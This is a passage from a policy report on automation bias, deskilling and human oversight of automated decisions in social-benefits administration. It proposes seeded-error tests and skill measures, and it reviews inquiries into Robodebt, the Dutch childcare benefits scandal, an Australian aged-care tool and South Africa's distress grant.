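*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday benefits work. The researchers gave 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules to each of 125 caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

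The questions were hard because they came from mistakes that government eligibility workers often make. Caseworkers who answered alone got 49% right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. The least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points and the most accurate by 27.

Gosciak and colleagues isolated the effect of bad advice by looking at 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Unaided caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it to 18 points below the unaided rate, roughly what guessing would achieve. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, those that at least three quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, where they cut accuracy by about two thirds.

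A tool can therefore improve an office's work while making its staff worse at catching mistakes. On those 35 questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18, so the chatbot would help on average if it were right more than about a third of the time (18 ÷ 53). A manager who tracked only average accuracy would see nothing wrong. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also rejected a lot of good advice, and even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

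Some of this may be specific to the experiment. No client depended on the answers, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. The participants also advise applicants rather than decide claims. Staff who decide claims may soon have similar help. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (May 2026) reported that a non-profit and an AI company were developing tools for them.

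In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested their AI system with officials who rule on unemployment claims in Colorado. The system drafted the follow-up questions that officials send to claimants and employers when the two sides disagree. In a randomized trial on past claims, the questions were much better than those in the office's historical records, and officials rated the system highly. However, officials in the trial who worked without AI did equally good work in about the same time, perhaps because people take more care in a trial than on an ordinary day. Without this control group, the agency would have had good reason to credit the AI with the improvement. The trial did not test whether officials noticed bad questions, but its design is a useful model for tests that do.

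### Can training help?

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

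In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. An agency should report the rate for trials with wrong advice, since reviewers have no chance to make this error in the others.

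The cadets had more training in AI, and they responded to relevant information. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. But Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign the training. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The comparison is therefore consistent with a benefit from training but cannot establish one. The cadets' advantage also did not extend to accepting good advice, since both groups failed to adopt correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

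The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who had little reason to be careful. The other four all used experts doing work that resembled their jobs. An agency cannot assume that a detection rate from a published experiment applies to it, because its staff, software and deadlines will be different.

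### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Many laws nevertheless rely on officials to catch a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), the review that Tom Crick cited, examines 41 policy documents and finds weaknesses in each of the three approaches they take.

Some of the documents restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can escape them by adding a token human review. Others rely on officials' discretion, which Green thinks officials often use badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from a risk-scoring program's recommendation, they frequently do so to detain someone the program would have released, and they are often harsher when the defendant is Black. A third group calls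 for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. These documents tend to recommend explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, although in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green's more serious charge is that promising human oversight legitimizes systems that governments should not use at all. Suppose a ministry would normally reject a program that gets 10% of claims wrong, but accepts it because officials will review every case. If the officials catch 30% of the errors, 7% of claimants still receive a wrong decision, and the ministry can blame the officials for it. The people who chose the program are then less accountable than if the program had run without review.

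In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in using a score if it may only support sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, it would have to change some of them, and then the court's worries about errors and bias apply.

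The best evidence against Green comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff worked for a time with risk scores that the software had miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. The staff were trained, were making real decisions, and could compare the score with the caller's account. Green cites this study but weighs it against a larger number of studies that point the other way.

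A different reply is that oversight fails because agencies design the job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of the problem. A reviewer who gets one minute per file and has to justify only disagreements will probably agree too often. One with more time and fewer files might do much better. The argument is plausible, but an agency that relies on it should have to show that its own reviewers do better.

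Green proposes much the same thing. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process. This moves some human control from individual cases to the choice of system, where a society can exercise it collectively. The hotline study is compatible with this proposal, since it provides the kind of evidence the agency would need.

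*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight concentrate on the person using the system and neglect the person it evaluates. A reviewer who catches every error in a claimant's file may still give the claimant no chance to question what the file leaves out. Reviewers' error-detection rates therefore complement measures of contestability but cannot replace them.

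### What happens to skill over time

People can become less vigilant before they lose knowledge. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later went wrong, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Most trials in government are too short to detect this. For example, the Los Angeles caseworkers' chatbot had a pilot in real offices that lasted only 14 weeks, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

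The first widely reported evidence that using AI might weaken people's own skills came from a study of doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

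This study was observational, and skill may not be the only thing that changed. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period but 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed. Patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from earlier patients. In examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than doctors had achieved alone a few months before. If the software helped at all, something other than lost skill probably contributed to the decline. The doctors were highly experienced, and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. They may have become less attentive when the software was off, which better habits could reverse quickly.

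A randomized trial gives firmer evidence about people learning a new skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code did badly. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and might have learned more anyway.

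The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it does not establish what happens over a career. But it points to a problem that a survey of current experts would miss. If a benefits office has excellent senior caseworkers who learned by deciding claims themselves, and junior ones who have only ever reviewed recommendations, its expertise would look secure until the senior staff retired.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm, the workplace in these studies most like a government office. The firm had automated the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Over several years, staff came to rely on the software and thought less about what it was doing. They became less able to assess its output, so they had little choice but to rely on it more. Managers did not notice because the work was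 still correct. The loss became obvious when the firm stopped using the software and employees struggled with a task they had been responsible for all along.

This case study covers one firm and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how common or how fast such erosion is. But its mechanism should transfer well to public administration, because caseworkers, like the accountants, apply detailed rules to files and remain answerable for results that software produces. The size of the Polish decline transfers much less well, because finding a growth on a moving image depends on fast perception, while deciding a claim depends on knowing the law and asking the right questions. Caseworkers can look up a rule they have half forgotten. But benefit rules change often, so a caseworker who stops practising may fall behind even if she forgets nothing.

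### The seeded-error test

An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she hadn't checked, her client might have received the wrong care plan. The story shows that reviewers can catch errors, but nobody knows how many wrong summaries other social workers have approved.

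In a seeded-error test, an agency supplies the missing total by mixing known wrong recommendations into its reviewers' normal work. Airport security already does something similar when it projects images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Suppose a benefits agency plants 200 wrong recommendations over a year, and reviewers catch 60. The detection rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. For a rate *p* measured on *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

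1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on their 30% catch rate is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or 6.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. Planting only 50 errors would double the margin. If reviewers caught 44 of 200 the following year, the drop from 30% to 22% could be due to chance, because the margin on the difference between the two years is 8.6 points.

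The formula treats the 200 results as independent, but ten reviewers might have handled 20 each, and some people are more careful than others. If *m* is the number of planted errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.1, it rises from 6.4 to about 10.8 points. Spreading the errors over more reviewers takes little extra effort and gives a more precise estimate.

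The detection rate also helps to interpret the override rate. If reviewers change 2% of ordinary recommendations, almost never change a right one, and catch 30% of real errors, the same share as for planted ones, then about 6.7% of all recommendations are wrong (0.02 ÷ 0.3). Reviewers correct 2%, and the other 4.7% reach claimants.

An agency has to design the test carefully to get a realistic answer:

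- **Few errors.** People overlook rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An agency that plants errors in a tenth of all files will make its reviewers look better than they are.
- **Varied errors.** Some should be visible in the file, such as income counted twice. Others should come to light only if the reviewer telephones the claimant.
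- **Right recommendations too.** A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the agency should also include cases in which it knows that the recommendation is right.
- **The whole route.** *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the software approves or refuses some claims without review, the agency should plant errors before that stage and count those that no reviewer ever sees.
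- **No harm to claimants.** The agency should use invented claims or altered copies of closed ones, and stop any planted decision before it takes effect.

The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which files are involved. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will hunt for planted errors and may learn to recognise them by small oddities. The agency should also repeat the test after staff have used a system for a year or two, since Spatola's research suggests that results from the first month may look better than later ones.

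A low detection rate has two possible causes. To separate them, the agency can give some reviewers the same files with no recommendation. In this invented example, both offices catch 30% of planted errors:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions with no recommendation | 75% | 35% |
| Right decisions with a wrong recommendation | 30% | 30% |
| Main problem | Reviewers defer to the software | Reviewers lack the skill |
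| Possible remedy | Record a judgment before showing the recommendation | Train staff on complete cases |

Reviewers in the first office can judge the claims but stop doing so when they see the software's recommendation, so more training in benefits law would probably help them little. In the second office, hiding the recommendation would not help much, because most reviewers cannot decide the claims without it.

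### Measuring retained expertise

Agencies need several measures of retained expertise because they can lose one part of it and keep the rest. Four measures would be practical for most agencies.

The most direct test is unaided performance on a sample of cases. Once a year, a random selection of staff would decide perhaps 100 closed claims with the software switched off, and the agency would compare their decisions with answers that two experts had agreed on. Using closed claims protects claimants. If the software gets 2% of claims wrong and people get 6% wrong, as in the imaginary parliament's benefits system, practising on live claims would harm four more claimants in every hundred. The agency should also make sure staff don't use other AI tools during the test, because the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, found civil servants using commercial ones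 outside official channels.

Individual skill is of limited use if too few people have it. A fallback drill measures how long the agency would need to staff a manual service. Suppose the agency receives 4,000 claims a week, and a caseworker without software can decide 25. It needs 160 caseworkers but can find only 60 who know how to do the work. They could decide 1,500 claims a week, so 10,000 people would be waiting after four weeks. A drill could show managers that some of the 160 caseworkers listed in a written plan had left, that others had no access to the paper forms, and that nobody remembered who could authorise an emergency payment. The agency should record the time until the manual service can keep up with new claims, not the time until the first person starts work.

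Between drills, the agency can track the share of staff who have ever done the task unaided and the share who have done so in the past year. These figures are easy to collect and give an early warning, because they fall as experienced people leave, well before any failure. But they are a poor substitute for testing. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

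The fourth measure is how much core knowledge the agency has outsourced. It could list the tasks that control of the system depends on, such as interpreting the law, turning it into rules, testing the program and explaining a refusal. For each, it would record whether its own employees can do the work without a contractor, and ask one of them to demonstrate it on a small example. An agency may have 500 capable caseworkers and nobody who can check whether a new version of the software follows the law. (Dependence on a supplier also involves contracts and access to data, which a skill test does not cover.)

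### Skills that nobody needs

A reasonable objection is that societies often abandon skills and are better off for it. Benefits clerks once worked out payments by hand, and governments should not pay staff to keep up their long multiplication. Practice takes time that staff could spend on claimants. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues themselves regard the loss of obsolete skills as part of the benefit of automation. An indicator that counted every lost skill as a loss of self-direction would therefore record some progress as decline.

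They object to people losing skills they need for work they are still responsible for. By this standard, a caseworker can forget how to calculate a payment by hand, because a calculator will do it and anyone can check the result, but she still needs to know what the law counts as income so that she can notice if the software counts it wrongly. Most of the skills worth keeping are like this second one in helping people recognise a mistake or say what a new rule should be. Far fewer people need these skills than would be needed to do all the work by hand.

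Keeping enough staff to take over the whole service is harder to justify, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Suppose regular practice for a reserve of caseworkers costs €200,000 a year. If a long outage has a one in 50 chance of happening each year, and the reserve would prevent €15 million of harm to claimants, the expected benefit is €300,000 a year and the practice is worth paying for. It might not be if another agency could lend trained staff within days. These estimates rely on guesses, and people tend to underestimate failures they have never experienced. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it obsolete, and brought it back in 2015 amid concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

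The academy could do this because other people still knew the subject and the stars had not changed. But the staff who run a country's benefits system may be the only people who know how to run it. Before giving up such a skill, an agency could estimate how long it would take to rebuild and who would teach it. If the only possible teachers are due to retire within five years, the agency needs to decide before they leave whether to keep the skill.

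## Inquiries into automated systems that went wrong

Few agencies test whether their staff can still catch the software's mistakes, so a serious fault may last until someone outside the agency forces an investigation. Judges and official investigators can often compel departments to hand over unpublished legal advice, emails and error estimates. Their reports give the most detailed evidence of how faulty automated systems stay in use and what gets them changed. In two of the cases below, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the governments have admitted fault and paid compensation. The other two, an Australian aged-care tool and the automated checks for a South African grant, are still in dispute.

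### Robodebt

Australia bases unemployment and student payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office by the year. From 2015, the Robodebt scheme compared the yearly figures with what people had told the welfare agency. If the two did not match, the agency asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes for a job that had ended years before. When people did not answer or could not find their payslips, the scheme spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment on file, often the whole year, and calculated a debt.

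Suppose Priya has no earnings for the first 13 fortnights of a year and claims benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13, or A$26,000 in total. The program spreads this total evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore flags A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

Compliance officers had investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The online system could start 20,000 investigations in a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Staff could correct a debt if somebody produced payslips, and a tribunal could cancel one, but no official had to check the sum if the person did not respond. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), he put the invalid debts at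 about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that amount.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging incomes might not be consistent with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the next level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, so Carney's reasoning stayed out of public view and the department went on averaging other people's incomes. Successful appeals like this one do not raise the rule-change rate, which is the share of successful appeals that lead to a new rule or program.

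Recipients, journalists and some frontline staff had also noticed the fault by early 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's letters and procedures but accepted that its calculations were accurate on the information available. Holmes later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Under pressure from the courts, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when a test case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato, was about to be heard. It then conceded the case. Refunds began in July 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

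### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a much smaller part in the Netherlands, where officials made most of the harmful decisions. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost of childcare. The authority took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed. A mother who received €9,000 and paid €900 of her €1,000 share could have to repay all €9,000.

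From 2013, a risk model scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past cases and that officials could not see why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

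Officials then demanded documents, stopped payments and decided what to recover. In some fraud investigations they treated all the clients of a childcare agency as suspects. They also refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Unlike the employees who operated Spain's BOSCO, they could have dropped a case whatever the model's score, but many worked in teams that presumed guilt.

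Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly towards one group of about 300 families and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and Parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017, also without much effect. Persistent work by a lawyer for the parents, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, finally forced the government to act.

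The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, and the first families received compensation that December. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), by a parliamentary committee of inquiry, criticised Parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. This number covers parents whom officials pursued for any reason, so it does not measure the harm done by the risk model.

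### The aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

A trained assessor first interviews older Australians who want government-funded help at home and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says the tool covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Fixed rules then convert the answers into a level of funding, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs help.

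The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026 and found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings. The law does not let assessors replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. The public could not work out how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to make the algorithms and the rules behind them available to the public. The other was to have a designated body monitor and audit automated decisions.

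Nobody has published how many people the tool placed at the wrong level. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which indicates how many people a fault could affect. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that the tool combines 11 validated measures whose errors compound. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Some errors would cancel out or leave the funding level unchanged, so validating the measures separately cannot show how accurate the whole tool is.

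Assessors, families and advocates noticed the problem within months of the launch in November 2025. In April, Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported assessors' complaints that the tool "handcuffs" their judgment. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, asserts that released emails show officials telling the minister three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the tool. If so, the minister knew about the restriction and accepted it.

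In April 2026, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the aged care assessments but not the algorithm itself. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the problems that were "accelerating decline". The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

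The department defends the tool by arguing that money for aged care is limited and that a standard tool shares it out consistently. It also cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023. The Ombudsman replied that those trials used earlier versions of the tool and took place under earlier legislation.

No general power to override the tool exists yet. The Ombudsman recommended one, but the department only "noted" the recommendation. In late November a parliamentary committee also proposed letting clinicians override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government expects to open a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should reach Parliament in the first half of that year.

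### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults with little or no income. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that it is now worth R370 a month and that about 8 million people receive it. Twala (2025), the High Court judge who heard a challenge to the grant's rules, describes how software checked whether applicants qualified. It looked for them in the databases of the tax, home affairs, unemployment insurance and student aid authorities, and checked with banks whether more than a set amount, now R624, had entered their accounts that month.

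People with nothing to live on could fail either check. The databases still listed people who had left a job or finished a course, and the bank check counted a loan, a gift or money held for a relative as if it were a wage. From April 2022, people could apply only online, so no official met them, and the bank check overrode the databases if the two conflicted. Applicants could appeal to a tribunal but could not give it new evidence, so a woman whose R700 deposit was her sister's rent money could not send it a letter from her sister.

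Researchers had noticed the fault by October 2021. SALDRU, a research unit at the University of Cape Town, and a National Treasury team reported that the unemployment data was one to two years old. This suggested that the checks were wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of the 13 million people eligible for the grant, or 35%. The estimate relied on discussions with officials and assumptions about how often people change jobs, because nobody had rechecked a random sample of refusals. The Treasury later defended the checks in court.

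Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala ruled that the database and bank checks were unconstitutional, that people must be able to apply at an office, and that appeals must accept new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala also ordered a plan to deal with late payments, because each month 10% to 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money.

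None of this has yet repaired the system. Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, allAfrica reported, and under South African law an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when officials told Parliament that they could not finalise a permanent basic income policy until it did, because the Treasury had insisted on waiting. The appeal is therefore delaying a decision about the country's aims as well as fixes to the software.

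The government has a serious case. It told the appeal judges that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Treasury had argued in the High Court that a scheme this large needs protection against fraud and that bank records were the most reliable check. The appeal judges asked whether an online system shuts out people without phones or internet access, and whether the government's kiosks were enough to help them.

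### The four cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Aged-care tool | Distress grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2015; online from 2016 | Risk model in 2013 | November 2025 | May 2020; online only from April 2022 |
| First documented warning | December 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, Palmen's memo | October 2025 by a campaigner's account; advocates by March 2026 | October 2021, SALDRU and Treasury team |
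| First adverse ruling or finding | March 2017, tribunal | August 2017, ombudsman (courts had sided with some parents earlier) | 26 October 2026, Ombudsman | 23 January 2025, High Court |
| Halt or amendment | November 2019 | October 2019, when the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule | Not yet; limited review route due January 2027 | Income limit raised in August 2022; checks not yet changed because of the appeal |
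| Start of repayment or repair | July 2020 | December 2019 | Not yet | Not yet |

The dates of the warnings are the least certain, because they depend on which documents investigators found and what they counted as a warning. Any measure of how long a reversal takes therefore depends on which warning it starts from. Robodebt ran for nearly five years after the lawyers' advice, but for less than three after the first tribunal ruling.

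In all these cases, people who recognised the fault could not change the rule. Carney could cancel one debt at a time, Palmen could write a memo, and an assessor can tell a client that the result looks wrong. The amount of human involvement does not separate the worse cases from the better ones. Dutch officials ruined families even though they had far more discretion than Australian aged-care assessors, who have none over the result.

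Even successful channels depended on each other. Amato's lawyers could bring a strong case partly because other recipients and journalists had already exposed how averaging worked. The Dutch reporters relied on members of parliament to get documents from ministers. Ombudsmen found fault early in the Netherlands and in the aged-care case, but they could only recommend changes. All three countries would score highly on a count of formal channels, despite these dependencies and limits.

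### Which published figures would have given a warning?

The sharpest change in the South African grant did not show up in its approval rate. After the rules tightened in April 2022, monthly applications fell from about 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but the approval rate was 69% in both months. To see the change, a researcher would have had to look at the number of approvals, or compare it with the number of people eligible, which the government estimated at 18.3 million.

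The regulations that introduced the digital process also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded people even if clerks had checked every form by hand. The fall therefore does not measure software errors, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes it to the digital process. The Institute for Economic Justice's *Historic judgment in SRD grant court case* says up to 11 million people were unfairly excluded. This is roughly the number of eligible people minus the number of recipients, so it includes people who never applied.

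Appeal results were misleading in South Africa as well. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case told the appeal court that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals and that the databases were wrong about a third of the time. A tribunal that is not allowed to consider new evidence will usually repeat the first decision, whether or not it was correct, so a 1% overturn rate does not show that the original decisions were right, though a minister could present it as proof. In the Netherlands, too, low success rates in court would have been falsely reassuring for years, because the highest court accepted the rule that caused the harm.

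Complaint figures are easy to dismiss while a system is new. By March 2026 the aged-care minister was calling complaints about the tool minimal, while its critics counted hundreds. Both could be right, because if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, about 80,000 people would have been assessed in the first five months, and 400 complaints would come from only 0.5% of them. Many of the people assessed are frail or have dementia, and some will have accepted whatever help they got without complaining.

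By January 2017, the department had publicly acknowledged that about one in five people who received an initial Robodebt letter turned out to owe nothing, which was the best early figure for the scheme. Ministers answered that this was not an error rate because the letters only requested information. They had a point, but the figure covered only people who had managed to clear themselves. The department should have asked how many of those who had not replied also owed nothing.

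Each government could have published a more informative number at little cost. The Australian welfare agency knew, or could have found out, what share of debts were based on averages alone. The Dutch tax authority could have reported how often it reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. Aged-care assessors cannot override the tool, so the override rate is zero by law, but they could record each time they disagree with it. If they disagreed 2% of the time in one region and 25% in another, the department would know where to send clinicians for a second opinion. For the South African grant, officials could have telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen people whom the software had refused.

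### Was automation to blame?

One way to divide the blame is to imagine caseworkers applying the same rules by hand, and then flawless software applying better rules.

The fault in Robodebt lay in the rule of averaging income. Automation applied that rule to far more people and removed the staff who might have questioned it. Caseworkers who averaged Priya's income would have raised the same unlawful debt, but they would have had time for far fewer people, and some would have telephoned her employer. Software that compared fortnightly payslips with fortnightly reports would have been lawful and probably useful.

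In the Dutch case, caseworkers applying the all-or-nothing rule would have reclaimed €9,000 over a missing €100 even without a risk model. Removing the model would have changed which families suffered and probably made the selection less discriminatory. A proportionate rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin, even with the model in place.

South Africa's bank check is harder to judge, because whether it made a mistake depends on what the law means by "income". Under the government's definition, any money that arrived counted as income, so refusing the woman with her sister's R700 was correct. Twala held that income means regular earnings from work or investments, which makes the same refusal wrong. The outdated databases were wrong under either definition, and both sides accepted in court that they were unreliable.

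Nobody can yet apply this test properly to the aged-care tool, because there is no independent estimate of its accuracy. The ban on overriding the tool comes from legislation, so Parliament could reverse it without changing any code.

Political will best explains why the faults lasted. Australia's government counted on large savings from Robodebt in its 2015 budget, and the department kept the scheme going after it lost at the tribunal. Twala found that the South African government had persisted with its checks to reduce the number of recipients. The Treasury denies any improper purpose, and the appeal judges may disagree with Twala. A parliament can legitimately restrict a benefit because money is limited, and it can do so openly by setting a lower income limit that voters can see and dispute. Voters don't get that debate when the savings depend on wrongly refusing eligible people.

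Automation can make such evasion easier, because a minister can describe a restriction as a technical result. But an index that measured only how automated a country's decisions were would have missed the main cause in at least two of these cases. It would also need to record who could change the rule and whether they had a reason to keep it.

### A system that works

Denmark has filled in people's tax returns for them since the late 1980s. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid, and the tax authority's computers calculate the tax. Each spring, taxpayers see the result and can correct most of the figures online until 1 May. If they do nothing, the calculation stands.

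The evidence that this works is unusually good, because it comes from random checks. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of about 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that employers and others report directly, compared with around 40% of the income they had to report themselves. The automated part of the system was therefore much more accurate. Because the experiment studied evasion, it is better evidence that Danes do not underpay on this income than that the computer never overcharges them.

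Robodebt used much the same kind of data, and it also treated silence as acceptance. But Danish income tax depends on yearly income, which the data records, while Australian benefits depend on fortnightly income. A Dane who disagrees can also see the figure and change it in a few minutes using recent documents, whereas an Australian had to find payslips from years before to disprove a debt.

Good administration in general does not explain the Danish success, because the same tax authority introduced EFI, an automated debt-collection system, in 2013. The government shut it down two years later after lawyers found that it had collected debts unlawfully. How one system performed is therefore weak evidence about the next, even within the same agency.

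### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries cover failures that somebody discovered and considered important enough to pursue, so these four cases are no basis for estimating what share of automated systems go wrong. Adding Denmark does not help, because it was included for its good record. The features the four cases share may not have caused the failures either, since many systems that work well also have tight budgets, worried staff and a few hundred complaints.

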